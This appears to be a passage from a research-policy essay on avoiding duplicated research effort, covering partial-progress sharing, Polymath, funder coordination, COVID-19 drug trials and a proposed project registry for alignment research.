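In a larger group, sharing may not be the only stable outcome, because researchers who expect everyone else to hide their progress may hide their own. Banerjee and colleagues show that, in a chain with proportional rewards, a few researchers can prevent this by committing in advance to share, if their combined ability is at least equal to that of any other individual.

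### Whether research divides into steps

Rewarding subtasks requires listing them first, but researchers often learn what the steps were only after taking them. Even with a complete list, the difficulty of each subtask can be very hard to judge. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner et al., 2025) describes an online collaboration that took 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as *x* times *y* equals *y* times *x*, and worked out which ones imply which others. This gave about 22 million questions of the same form. Contributors or their computers settled the vast majority quickly, but around two dozen needed their own delicate constructions, and the hardest took several months. Rewards based on the wording of the questions would have been far too low for the hard ones.

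A field could instead judge difficulty afterwards, for example by how long a question stayed open. That would encourage sharing only if researchers trusted the judges at the time they were deciding whether to reveal a step. At present, no single body sets the rewards for most research. Colleagues, journals and hiring committees give credit separately, and they may all favour the person who finishes.

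The model also leaves out dead ends, since every subtask has a solution that someone will eventually find. Researchers in the model also cannot stop work and wait for a rival's next result, as drug companies may have done after the 2017 reporting rule. Finally, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a rival's chance of solving a step does not rise with the time already spent on it. This probably makes hiding progress look better than it is, because in reality Ben may be nearly finished when Ana decides to keep quiet.

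Sharing can also send everyone to the same next subtask, which Banerjee and colleagues call herding. In their model, herding does no harm if the most capable researchers are better at everything by the same factor, but it slows the group down if people specialise. In one of their examples, ten researchers face ten separate subtasks, and each can solve a different one quickly and the others only slowly. They take an average of 5 months if they all move together from one subtask to the next, but 2.9 months if each works on their own specialty.

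### A contest with and without disclosure

Boudreau and Lakhani tested early sharing in a two-week contest on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to solve problems. Harvard Medical School supplied the task of writing an algorithm to identify the gene segments that make up a large set of genetic sequences. An automatic test scored each submission for accuracy and speed.

The 733 people who signed up were divided at random into three groups of equal skill. In the first group, participants could see each other's scores during the contest but could not see each other's code until it ended. In the second, everyone could read each submission as soon as it arrived. The third group followed the first group's rules for one week, then switched to the second group's.

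| | Disclosure at the end | Switch after one week | Immediate disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score, scaled to 100 | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

People did less work under immediate disclosure. Fewer took part, and those who did averaged 3.0 submissions each, compared with 6.9 in the group that kept its code secret. (The paper prints 3.9, which does not match its own totals.) They also reported working 10 hours instead of 14, although only 60 percent answered that question. Some of the difference was probably saved effort, because 30 of the 33 active participants read other people's code, about 34 submissions each, and could learn from tests they had not run.

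The prize rules may explain another part of the drop. The total prize money was the same, but under immediate disclosure half of it went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used. This split was meant to reward useful intermediate work, but it made the prizes for the top five half as large as in the group that kept its code secret. The contest cannot separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of the split.

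The best entries were much better with immediate disclosure, although the median was slightly lower. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against expecting higher scores elsewhere. Each rule had only one trial, so a single excellent early submission could have raised a whole group's scores. Participants also got a reliable score after every attempt and could see at once which code was worth copying, which few research questions allow.

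### The cost of copying the leader

Convergence happens when people copy the leading approach and explore less. Three experts classified the submissions by the combination of techniques they used, and found 30 percent fewer combinations under immediate disclosure than when code was kept secret. This count alone is weak evidence, because a group that submits less will usually try fewer things. But two submissions chosen at random were also more likely to use the same approach under disclosure, with about a 15 percent chance compared with 10 percent under secrecy. Individual scores under disclosure also rose together near the top, whereas under secrecy they moved up and down independently.

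Whether convergence does harm depends on how informative an early lead is. Suppose ten researchers can choose among five approaches. If an approach can work, each person who tries it has an independent 50 percent chance of success. The table gives the chance that at least one person solves the problem.

| Chance that an approach is capable of working | All ten on the leading approach | Two on each approach |
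|---|---|---|
| Leading one 40%, others 15% each | 40% | 57% |
| Leading one 80%, others 5% each | 80% | 66% |

When the lead is weak evidence, the group does better if its members try different approaches, but each person who sees the lead may still choose the option that looks safest. Boudreau and Lakhani note that early disclosure could therefore lock a community into an inferior approach. One remedy is to delay sharing until people have explored on their own. In their experiment, the group that began sharing after a week tried nearly as many approaches as the group that never shared, and it had the highest median score, though its best entry scored well below the best under immediate disclosure.

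### The Polymath Project

Mathematicians have shared partial progress without any prize money. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers of Cambridge proposed on his blog that a large group could solve a research problem through many small public comments. Contributors to the first attempt, Polymath1, ranged from amateurs to elite professionals, according to Barany, in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*. They looked for an elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which says that any large enough share of the points in a high-dimensional grid contains a complete line of a certain kind. They had a convincing outline in six weeks but took closer to six months to write it up.

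In 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes differ by at most 70 million. Several people were soon posting small improvements to this bound, and they organised themselves into the eighth Polymath project. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) describes how they split the work into five parts, with each group passing its advances to the next. Within about three months they had reduced the bound to 4,680. Participants also caught repeats of older work. When they found the best choice for one function in the argument, somebody quickly pointed out that an earlier paper already contained it.

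Partial sharing suited this project unusually well. The parts fitted together in a known way, and anyone could measure an improvement by how far it lowered the bound. Terence Tao, who helped lead the project, recalls that ten minutes of work could earn someone a brief world record. Contributors therefore got immediate recognition for small steps, much as Banerjee and colleagues recommend.

The next large advance came from outside the group. James Maynard had read some of the posts but avoided working too close to the project because he did not want to compete with it. He returned to an older idea of his own and found a simpler method that reduced the bound to 600 without the hardest part of Zhang's argument. Tao had independently begun to reach similar conclusions, so public collaboration did not prevent this overlap. Maynard and the group agreed to publish separately, then worked together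 to reduce the bound to 246. If everyone had been working on improving Zhang's method, the community might have found Maynard's later.

### Credit and checking

Polymath papers appeared under a shared pseudonym, D.H.J. Polymath, while a public wiki recorded who had taken part. The pseudonym avoided arguments about who counted as an author, but it was risky for people without permanent jobs. Pace Nielsen, who did not yet have tenure, wrote that he did not know whether his university would count his contribution as co-authorship. Maynard had a similar concern about hiring committees. Participants also made their mistakes in public, and Gergely Harcos posted several proofs of a claim that turned out to be false. He did not regret it, and found that his part in the project attracted more attention than his other work.

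Other Polymath projects achieved less. Polymath4 sought a faster method guaranteed to find large primes, but produced only a modest partial result. Polymath7 stalled, though another publication later used some of its ideas. By April 2018 mathematicians had launched only sixteen Polymath problems. Aniket Kittur, who studied Polymath, told Inverse's *Dream Teams* that it had started at an unusually favourable time, when people were experimenting with online collaboration. He also thought that parallel comment threads were hard to follow, and both he and Gowers saw credit as a major obstacle.

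Polymath also relied on moderators to read and combine contributions, which limited its size. The Equational Theories Project, which Tao helped to start in 2024, replaced much of that work with software. Contributors submitted proofs in Lean, which checked them automatically, so more than fifty people could build on each other's results without knowing or trusting one another. A script stopped two people from claiming the same task at once. Because each shared proof could logically imply answers to other questions, contributors had to prove only about 600,000 of the 22 million answers directly. They completed the main task in April 2025, and the resulting paper names 34 authors instead of using a pseudonym.

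Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but people still have to check that it proves the intended statement. Work that depends on experiments or judgement would need more human review. Other large mathematics projects, including one to write a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, have adopted the same system for claiming and checking tasks.

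## Coordination among funders

Most fields have no equivalent of the Equational Theories Project's software, which stops two teams from taking on the same task. Funders can sometimes prevent this duplication because they read proposals before the work begins, when teams with the same plan can still change course. They can refuse a proposal, require changes as a condition of funding, or pay several teams to divide a task, as the sponsors of the mouse genome consortium did. People who run registries or project boards don't have that power. But funders control only their own money, so a team they refuse may find funding elsewhere.

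### Double funding, overlap and gaps

Funders coordinate for three different reasons, and each requires a different comparison.

| Aim | What happens without coordination | What funders have to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid double funding | Two funders pay one team for the same work | One applicant's grants and pending applications |
| Avoid unplanned overlap | Two teams do the same work | Proposals from different applicants |
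| Cover gaps | Nobody does work that several funders want | All funders' plans and a list of open questions |

Finding an overlap helps only if the funder has a better use for the money. Suppose one funder receives proposals from the twenty researchers in the earlier example, who chose their problems at random. On average the proposals cover 12.8 different problems, so 7.2 proposals are surplus. If attempts are independent and the funder refuses the surplus proposals, the expected number of solved problems falls from 5.2 to 3.8. If it instead persuades those teams to take the untouched problems, the number rises to 6.0. Refusing the surplus proposals without redirecting the teams does no harm only if the attempts on the same problem would have been identical.

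### Award databases

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs RePORTER, a public database of projects that it and several other agencies have funded. A researcher can find a project there soon after the award, often years before the first paper. A tool called Matchmaker compares a project's text with the rest of the database and ranks the closest matches.

RePORTER leaves out unfunded applications. Staff at NIH and some other agencies can search those through an internal system, according to *Biomedical Research* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. The internal system is more useful for preventing overlap because it includes projects that have not started, but outside researchers cannot use it.

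Public summaries are often too short to show whether two projects are the same. In 2012, officials told GAO that even applications with identical titles could have different aims, and that they had to phone colleagues at other agencies for details. Topics such as breast cancer had so many projects that officials often checked only the applicant's own other grants, which can catch double funding but not a different team doing the same work.

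The agencies have since connected more of their records. In fiscal year 2019, the Defense Department's medical research programmes began using NIH's internal system to check applications. NIH staff told GAO that their biggest remaining difficulty was research outside the system, including work with private or foreign funding. For this research, they rely mainly on what applicants disclose.

### How many suspected duplicates proved real

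In January 2013 *Nature* published the best-known search for double funding. Virginia Tech's *Double-dipping scientists may have received millions in duplicate funding* (2013) describes how Harold Garner's team downloaded 858,717 grant and contract summaries from four US agencies and a breast cancer charity. Software ranked pairs of summaries by similarity of wording. The team then read the 1,300 most similar pairs and judged that 167 overlapped significantly, according to The Transmitter's *Money matters*. Those grants were worth about $200 million, of which perhaps $69 million paid for the same work twice.

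Garner's team could not confirm that any of the pairs were duplicates, because the full grant files were not public. Some funders may have cut a budget to remove the overlap, and scientists often ask two agencies to pay for different parts of one project. Physics Today's *Duplication of grant funding may have reached 70 million* adds that only a third of the grants ran at the same time. The others may have been legitimate requests to continue a project after the first grant ended.

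Garner also suggested that the true figure could be as high as 2.5 percent of research funding, or $5.1 billion since 1985. He assumed that the software misses as many duplicate grants as plagiarised papers. The resulting estimate is more than seventy times the $69 million his team found, so it is little more than a guess. Garner had founded a company that sells a commercial version of the software.

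Auditors and agency staff who could read the full files confirmed very few cases.

| Check | Projects examined | Suspected duplicates | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garner's team, 2013 | 858,717 summaries | 167 pairs | Unknown, no access to full files |
| NIH, awards from fiscal year 2018 | About 47,000 | 6 cases | 1 |
| Health department's inspector general, 2020 | 116 | Not reported | 0 |
| GAO, 2022 | 25 | Not reported | 1, which staff had already fixed |

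In the case NIH confirmed, one investigator held two awards for the same research, and NIH ended one of them. Staff had missed the overlap before the award because the applicant wrongly reported none. NIH's *Case Study in Research Integrity* describes a similar case in which an investigator and a university certified "no overlap" between virtually identical applications, and the government paid for the project twice. Text matching is a useful check on such statements.

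The inspector general's sample was too small to rule out a modest rate of duplicate grants. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health Has Controls to Mitigate the Risk* (2020) covered 71 grants to the three investigators with the most grants, and 45 chosen at random from the rest. If 5 percent of all grants had a duplicate, a random sample of 45 would still contain none about one time in ten. The auditors also looked only for duplicates within NIH.

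In *Biomedical Research* (2022), GAO compared 25 Defense Department projects with those of NIH and the Department of Veterans Affairs, and found one real overlap, with an NIH project. Defense and NIH staff had already noticed it. At their request, the researcher's university removed a major task from the Defense project, and the department cut the budget to match.

These checks are better at finding one team paid by two funders for the same study than two teams with the same idea. A scientist who applies twice tends to reuse text, whereas separate teams describe the same study in their own words. For the same reason, duplicate contributions on GitHub often had titles with few words in common. The low numbers in the table are therefore good evidence that double funding is rare at NIH, but weak evidence about unplanned overlap between teams.

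Counting projects on the same topic produced a much higher figure. GAO's *Federal Autism Activities* (2013) classed 1,018 of 1,206 federally funded autism projects, or 84 percent, as potentially duplicative because they shared an objective in the government's research plan. Twenty projects from five agencies shared the objective of learning how to spread proven treatments and services in different communities, but each could have tested a different way of doing so. Public members of the committee that coordinates autism research rejected the measure in a letter, IACC (2014).

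The committee later asked people helping to revise its plan to look for duplication. They named no duplicated projects, but they noticed that several organisations were building genetic databases and might be sequencing the same people's DNA. The committee encouraged them to publish lists of whose DNA they held and to use shared identifiers. Counting projects per objective or comparing summaries would not have revealed this possible overlap.

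### A systematic review before a new trial

Funders can also ask applicants to show that earlier studies have not answered their question. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) requires applicants to base new studies on a review of the existing evidence.

Trials of aprotinin, a drug surgeons used to reduce bleeding in heart operations, are a standard example of duplicated research. Fergusson, Glass and colleagues (2005), in *Randomized controlled trials of aprotinin in cardiac surgery*, found 64 trials from 1987 to 2002 and recalculated the combined result after each one. By the twelfth trial, in 1992, it was clear that the drug reduced the need for blood transfusions, and the later trials barely changed the estimate. The trial reports typically cited only about a fifth of the earlier trials.

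An up-to-date review would have given funders grounds to refuse many of the next 52 trials, but a ban on aprotinin research would have been a mistake. A trial of 2,331 patients, published in 2008, compared aprotinin with two alternatives and found more deaths among patients who received aprotinin. The trial's early results led the manufacturer to take the drug off the market. Funders therefore need to ask whether a treatment has been tested and which outcomes remain uncertain.

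A review of finished studies misses those still under way, so applicants also need to search trial registries. The requirement affects only teams that need the funder's money, and most of the surveyed teams that duplicated COVID-19 reviews did not.

### Hydroxychloroquine and the RECOVERY trial

COVID-19 drug trials allow a comparison between scattered and coordinated research. Early in 2020, a small French study drew attention to hydroxychloroquine, the malaria drug that later had the most duplicate reviews in PROSPERO. By July, one in six of the more than 1,200 COVID-19 trials was testing hydroxychloroquine or the closely related chloroquine, according to STAT's *Data show panic and disorganization dominate the study of Covid-19 drugs* (2020).

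Many of the trials were too small to answer the question alone. Suppose a drug reduces deaths from 25.7 to 22.9 percent of patients. A trial with 100 people in each group would detect this only about 7 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance, it would need about 3,700 in each group.

*Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* (Axfors, Schmitt and colleagues, 2021) combined the available results from 26 hydroxychloroquine trials with 10,012 patients. About two thirds of those patients came from two large trials, RECOVERY in the UK (4,716) and the World Health Organization's Solidarity trial (1,853). The other 24 trials averaged 143 patients each. The drug did not reduce deaths, and the combined odds of dying were 11 percent higher with it. The small trials added information once they were pooled, but doctors needed an answer sooner.

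The RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments produced a result in June 2020. A publicly funded team at the University of Oxford had enrolled the first patient on 19 March, and within three months more than 11,000 people had joined at about 175 hospitals. The trial randomly assigned patients to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several drugs. All the drugs shared one comparison group, so the trial needed fewer patients. Testing four drugs in separate trials with 2,000 people in each group would take 16,000 people. Four drug groups of 2,000 and a shared comparison group of 4,000 take 12,000 and give a more precise answer.

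| Drug in RECOVERY | Patients given the drug | Patients given usual care | Deaths within 28 days, drug and usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | 1,561 | 3,155 | 27.0% and 25.0% |
| Dexamethasone | 2,104 | 4,321 | 22.9% and 25.7% |

Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, helped the sickest patients most, reducing deaths among those on ventilators from 41.4 to 29.3 percent. Few other trials could have detected such effects. Bugin and Woodcock (2021), in *Trends in COVID-19 therapeutic clinical trials*, examined 2,895 trial arms (treatment groups within trials) and found that only 5 percent belonged to trials that were randomised and large enough to give reliable results.

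The UK coordinated more than funding. Its chief medical officers urged hospitals to enrol patients in a few national trials and discouraged doctors from giving unproven drugs outside them. The NIHR directed hospital research staff to priority studies. RECOVERY also had short forms and could follow patients through National Health Service records. Without similar coordination across countries, the French-led Discovery trial struggled to recruit. It planned to enrol 3,200 people across Europe, but by early May 2020 it had about 740 in France and one in Luxembourg. Although the countries shared a plan, each had its own approvals, budgets and rival trials.

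But central direction also delayed research on other diseases, because the NIHR paused the setup of most other studies at hospitals. A design error in a single large trial can also mislead everyone who relies on its results. Critics argued that RECOVERY's dose of hydroxychloroquine was too high, and Solidarity also used a relatively high dose. Smaller trials with lower doses found no clear benefit either, which made the dose a less likely explanation for the lack of benefit in the large trials.

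The UK kept more than one large trial on its priority list, which proved useful in testing tocilizumab, a drug that suppresses the immune system. Several smaller trials had given conflicting results. In January 2021 REMAP-CAP, an international trial in intensive care, reported that the drug reduced deaths. RECOVERY confirmed the benefit a month later in a comparison of 4,116 patients, in which 31 percent of those given tocilizumab died, compared with 35 percent of those under usual care. The second trial was a worthwhile replication, and both were large enough to be informative.

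BARDA, the US agency that develops medicines for public health emergencies, funded several companies' vaccine candidates at once to make it more likely that at least one would succeed. GAO called this a possible example of necessary duplication. BARDA disagreed that it was duplication, because each company used a different technology. On the definition used here, BARDA is right about any candidates whose methods truly differed, since these were parallel attempts.

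### Alignment's funders in 2026

The largest joint funding arrangement in alignment research is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. In this joint call, several funders support one competition with one set of rules. The institute's *How to apply* describes a single government portal and two stages, a short expression of interest and then a full application. Researchers can therefore approach all the backers at once, and staff can compare proposals that might otherwise have gone to different organisations.

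The fund began with £15 million. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first round supported about 60 projects in eight countries, an average of roughly £450,000 each, and the government announced a second round. The UK AI Security Institute lists Canadian and Australian government bodies, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences among the other backers. The institute's research agendas list the questions it considers important, but not the proposals it has turned down.

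Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is the largest philanthropic funder in the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Coefficient Giving, which is Transformer's main funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. In February 2025 it invited proposals in 21 research areas and expected to award about $40 million, so the 2024 figure is a poor guide to its later spending. Its public database gives the recipient, amount, date and topic of each grant it lists. These details are enough to find and contact a team, but often not enough to judge whether two projects overlap.

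The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from the investor Jaan Tallinn and combines the judgments of several recommenders. Each recommender estimates how valuable successive amounts of money would be to each applicant. A computer program simulates the recommenders taking turns spending small sums from their shares of the budget. At each turn, the recommender funds whichever applicant they value most, given what the others have already allocated. The donors decide how much weight each recommender gets and make the final decisions.

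Letting recommenders spend separately gives different results from averaging their scores. Suppose three recommenders control $100,000 each, and two projects could each use the full $300,000. One recommender scores an unusual project at 10 and the others score it at 2, while all three score a safer project at 6. The safer project has the higher average, 6 compared with 4.7, so averaging would give it all the money. If each recommender instead funds their own top choice, the unusual project gets $100,000.

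If two separate funders both like a project, each may hold back in the hope that the other will pay, much as drug companies may wait for each other's trial results. Taking turns also deals with this problem, because recommenders in the simulation can see what others have given and make up any shortfall. The fund publishes the organisations it supports and the amounts, but researchers learn little from this about the projects it considered and rejected.

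Other arrangements share proposals at an earlier stage. In 2023 Nonlinear, a non-profit, ran a common application that reached more than fifty potential funders of AI safety work. Manifund, a funding website, displays many proposals publicly while applicants are still seeking money, along with donors' comments and contributions. It therefore works partly as a project board and carries the same risk that a rival will take an idea. There appears to be no complete, current database of alignment grants from all the main funders, and nothing comparable to NIH's internal system for pending applications.

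### The case for separate decisions

Close coordination makes a field depend on fewer judgments. Suppose any one funder would accept a good but unusual proposal 20 percent of the time. If three funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. If they make one joint decision, the chance stays at 20 percent. Separate decisions also make bad proposals more likely to be funded. A bad proposal that each funder would accept 5 percent of the time has a 14 percent chance of being accepted by at least one of the three.

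Evidence on grant reviewing favours some overlap among funders, so that a proposal rejected by one can be considered by another. Bornmann and Schweiger (2025), in *Reforming research funding*, cite studies in which reviewers filtered out flawed proposals fairly well but struggled to rank the good ones. Some of the best-ranked rejected proposals later outperformed accepted ones on publication and citation measures. Review panels also tended to avoid risky work. A second review is worth less if the funders consult the same advisers, because their errors will then be similar.

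Google DeepMind's interpretability team concluded in 2025 that the field had probably invested too much in sparse autoencoders. If every funder had followed one plan a year earlier, when the method was popular, sparse autoencoders might have received even more money and the alternatives less. A joint plan could also have reserved money for the alternatives, but only if someone involved had thought they were worth funding.

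Bornmann and Schweiger propose more shared reviewing. In one version, a journal and a funder would jointly review the plan for a registered report. This would save reviewers' time, but one mistaken review could deprive a team of both funding and publication. Bornmann and Schweiger acknowledge that the scheme is poorly suited to large projects and software development.

Funders can share information and still make their own decisions. Bornmann and Schweiger cite an estimate that applicants bear about 85 percent of the total cost of grant competitions, so a common application could save a great deal of work even if each funder judged it separately. Funders could exchange proposals and lists of awards at the start but withhold their scores until each had decided, to keep their judgments independent.

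## Which mechanisms suit alignment research

Funders can compare only the projects that ask them for money, so they miss the large share of alignment research that companies pay for themselves. Unlike medicine, mathematics and open-source software, the field is small and growing quickly, and many of its projects last weeks instead of years. These differences affect every other mechanism for reducing duplicated effort.

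### A small field with short projects

In 2025, roughly 600 people at about 70 organisations worked full-time on technical AI safety, which includes alignment research. This count leaves out many academics and company staff. The field grows by about 20 percent a year, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. At that rate, it doubles in just under four years, and at least one person in six joined within the past year.

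Many experienced alignment researchers have been in the field for only a few years. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) recruited 28 of them for *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* to propose ways of correcting faults in AI models. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a relevant paper, but they averaged only two and a half years in the field. People this new are less likely to know what others have tried or are trying now.

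Alignment research is a small field, which makes duplicated effort easier to reduce. If people work in teams of three, about 200 projects are under way at any time, and a researcher could read a one-line summary of each in under an hour. Nobody could do that for systematic reviews, because the PROSPERO registry publishes thousands of new records a month.

There appears to be no survey of how long alignment projects take, but Apart Research's studio and fellowship, which last from a few weeks to a few months, give some idea. A 300-hour project takes about eight weeks full-time, so a warning about duplicated work that arrives two months after the start is too late for many teams.

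Researchers commonly publish on arXiv or on two discussion websites, the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, without waiting for a journal. But much of the work inside companies stays private. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on adjusting models' behaviour after their initial training, mostly at AI companies. This rough figure suggests that companies do a large share of the work. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published research agendas, but Arb Research lists no public alignment agenda for OpenAI beyond one researcher's personal views.

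Some findings are also risky to publish, because a detailed account of how to bypass a model's safeguards can help people misuse it. Researchers still publish many such accounts. Arb Research lists 57 outputs on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) from the year to November 2025. Outsiders cannot count the findings teams withhold.

### The yearly shallow reviews

Arb Research's yearly survey, which reached its third edition in 2025, is the closest thing to a record of who is doing what in alignment research. Its makers call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of the work and spend only about two hours on each entry.

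To make it, they used software to gather more than 3,000 links from arXiv, the forums, newsletters, conferences and lists of researchers' publications. A language model made a cautious first selection, which people then checked by hand. They kept about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, partly because the field had grown and partly because they had searched harder. They sorted the links into about 70 research agendas. A typical entry gives an agenda's aim, some of the people involved, its funders, published criticisms, recent outputs and an estimate of how many people work on it. Ten acquaintances in the field read the draft, and 50 researchers were asked to check the parts they knew best.

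Judging by the estimates, unplanned overlap seems most likely in the large agendas. Three people work on the "learning-theoretic agenda", which seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and they presumably know each other's plans. More than 100 work on red-teaming, so two teams could easily attack the same model in the same way without knowing it. A tool for sharing plans would help the large agendas much more than the small ones.

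Arb Research warns that the review uses only public information and mostly covers work that is already clear enough to write up as a paper. It adds that the absence of a person or paper is not strong evidence that they are irrelevant. A reader from AE Studio, one of the organisations in the review, also reported that its entry gave invented titles for three pieces of work, though the links led to real work, and listed a criticism that did not exist. Anyone searching for earlier work by those titles would not have found it.

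A yearly review also comes too late for short projects. The average wait between a paper's appearance and the next edition is about six months, in which a team could complete three consecutive eight-week projects. The 2025 edition lists two papers by different teams with "Inoculation Prompting" in the title, a technique that prompts a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards. The shared name suggests that the teams knew of each other by the time they published, but the review listed their papers together only after both had finished.

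The review's makers wrote in the comments that they were considering updating it continuously. That would shorten the delay, but the review would still cover only finished work unless researchers also reported their plans.

### How each mechanism fits

| Mechanism | What favours it in alignment | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Full registration | Newcomers could see plans they would not otherwise hear about | Plans change within weeks, so detailed entries go out of date |
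| Preprints and forum posts | Researchers already use them | They cannot warn a team that started at the same time |
| Open-problem lists | Newcomers need ideas of a suitable size | Problems age as methods and models change |
| Claims boards | The field is small enough to read every entry | Idle claims build up unless they expire |
| Reports of failure | Many teams try the same methods | Writing them earns little credit |
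| Sharing partial progress | Code, data and trained models save other teams time | Short projects have few intermediate results, and people may copy the leader |
| Coordination among funders | Funders read plans before the work starts | Companies fund their own work |

Reports of failure probably suit alignment research best. A team can publish one without revealing what it will do next, and an informal post is enough, as Google DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders showed. When many teams use the same method, they can all learn from one team's failure. Such reports can become outdated, because a method that failed on one model may work on a newer one.

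Posting results early matters more when projects are short. If a team waited nine months for a journal, four others could complete the same eight-week project one after another before the article appeared. Alignment researchers already avoid most of this delay, so persuading more of them to post preprints would achieve little. Making results easier to find would help more, because they are scattered across arXiv, forums and company websites.

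Full registration suits alignment research poorly because a team that changes direction after a week of experiments would have to keep revising a form as long as PROSPERO's or leave a misleading entry in place. A claim of a few lines is easier to keep accurate. Claims would also cover the period between the start of a project and its first public result, which preprints don't cover.

Sharing partial progress is most useful when a step takes a lot of work or compute to repeat. Google DeepMind's public collections of sparse autoencoders, for example, let other teams study them without training their own. Daily notes on an eight-week experiment would probably save others less time than the notes would take to read.

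### Whether a light registry would pay

A light registry would be a claims board for the whole field. Each entry would list the question, the general method, a contact and an expected finishing date, and would expire on that date unless someone renewed it. Whether the registry is worth the effort depends on five quantities that nobody appears to have measured for alignment, so the following calculation is only illustrative.

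Suppose a project takes 300 hours and has a 10 percent chance of repeating one that another team has already started. Teams post 60 percent of their projects. A team that searches finds half of the relevant entries, and in a quarter of those cases it changes its plan before doing any work. The average saving per project is

$$300\times0.10\times0.60\times0.50\times0.25=2.25\text{ hours}.$$

If posting and searching take about an hour in total, the registry saves more than twice that. But if teams find only a quarter of the relevant entries and act on only an eighth of those, it saves 0.56 hours, which is less than the time it takes to use. The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the row that halves both shares.

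| Change to the example | Hours saved per project |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| Teams find half as many entries and act on half as large a share | 0.56 |
| Half of all projects are in companies that post nothing | 1.13 |
| Projects take 100 hours | 0.75 |
| Overlapping teams make independent attempts | 0.68 |

The last row follows from the example of the twenty researchers, in which a second independent attempt was worth 70 percent as much as an attempt on an untouched problem. Moving the second team to an untouched problem therefore adds only 30 percent of the value of an attempt there. On these numbers, a registry is worth running only if the projects it prevents are close copies.

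With the other figures unchanged, the registry breaks even when 4.4 percent of projects repeat earlier ones. Measured rates in other fields range from about 1 percent on GitHub to 13 percent among COVID-19 reviews. The studies counted duplicates differently, but their rates fall on both sides of 4.4 percent, so a registry could easily prove worthwhile or not.

Reducing the time a registry takes is safer than relying on people to search well. Applicants to funders and training programmes already write project summaries, which they could allow a registry to reuse. If software also did most of the searching, and each project needed only 15 minutes of a person's time, the registry would save more time than it took even if it saved only 0.56 hours per project. One training programme could try this with one group of participants, count the overlaps and ask the people who changed their plans what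 they did instead.

### When repetition is useful

Critics of a registry can object that alignment needs more repetition, because its methods are unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a "lack of stable scientific consensus" in work on the risks of the most advanced AI systems. If researchers are unsure which experiments to trust, a second team may do more good by repeating one than by starting something new.

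Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives this objection some support, because a reader who saw only its first result would have been too optimistic. AI agents developed ways of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. On the chat data they had used to develop it, their best method closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor and the best achievable result. It closed 94 percent on mathematics but only 47 percent on coding. When researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, they found no statistically significant improvement.

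However, these were deliberate tests in new settings, and a registry would make such tests easier to plan. Accidental repeats are less useful because two teams that independently pick the same question are likely to pick the same popular method. Suppose 20 of every 100 results are wrong. Repeating the work with an unrelated method that is also wrong 20 percent of the time would contradict 16 of them. If the second team's method shares the original flaw in 15 of those 20 cases, the repeat would contradict only four.

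Shared errors are a particular concern when AI agents do the research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that both humans and agents miss, which would leave everyone falsely confident. Agents built on the same model may well make the same errors, so running one agent twice is a weak check.

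A registry could still reduce useful repetition if it discouraged a second team with a different method from starting, or if that team read the first team's plan and copied its method. Teams could reduce this risk by stating in their entries whether they would welcome an independent replication. The two teams could then agree on the question, work separately and compare their results at the end.

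### Whether public plans attract a crowd

Public plans might also steer researchers towards the same topics. A newcomer who sees that a well-known team has claimed a question may decide it is important. In the TopCoder contest, programmers who could see each other's code tried fewer approaches than those who could not.

A registered claim attracts other researchers less than working code does, because it does not show that an approach succeeds. It also discourages them from joining, since another team has already started. Some crowding could still occur, and how much would depend on the registry's design. A page that ranked projects by popularity would concentrate attention on a few, whereas one that showed how many teams had claimed each question would point readers towards the neglected ones. Keeping plans private would not prevent crowding either, because employers, funders and influential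 papers already steer researchers towards certain topics.

### Company projects and private matching

Companies are unlikely to post their plans. A plan may reveal an unreleased model or a commercial strategy, and the company gains little in return if its rivals post nothing. In the registry calculation, if half of all projects are at companies that don't post, the time saved falls from 2.25 hours to 1.13, barely more than the time the registry takes to use.

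Private matching could find some of these overlaps without making the plans public. It would need an intermediary that companies trust, and could work as follows:

1. Each team sends the intermediary a short description of its project and says whether it is willing to be introduced to a team doing similar work.
2. The intermediary compares the description with the others it holds.
3. If two projects overlap and both teams have agreed in advance, it introduces them.
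4. The teams decide how much to tell each other, and whether to divide the work, combine it or carry on separately.

Asking for agreement in advance matters because even a question such as "Would you like to meet a team with a similar project?" reveals that such a team exists. In a field with only a few large companies, the recipient might guess which one. If teams agree in advance, a team that hears nothing cannot tell whether there was no match or the other team declined. The same arrangement would suit findings that are risky to publish, since the intermediary would need only a general description of the weakness.

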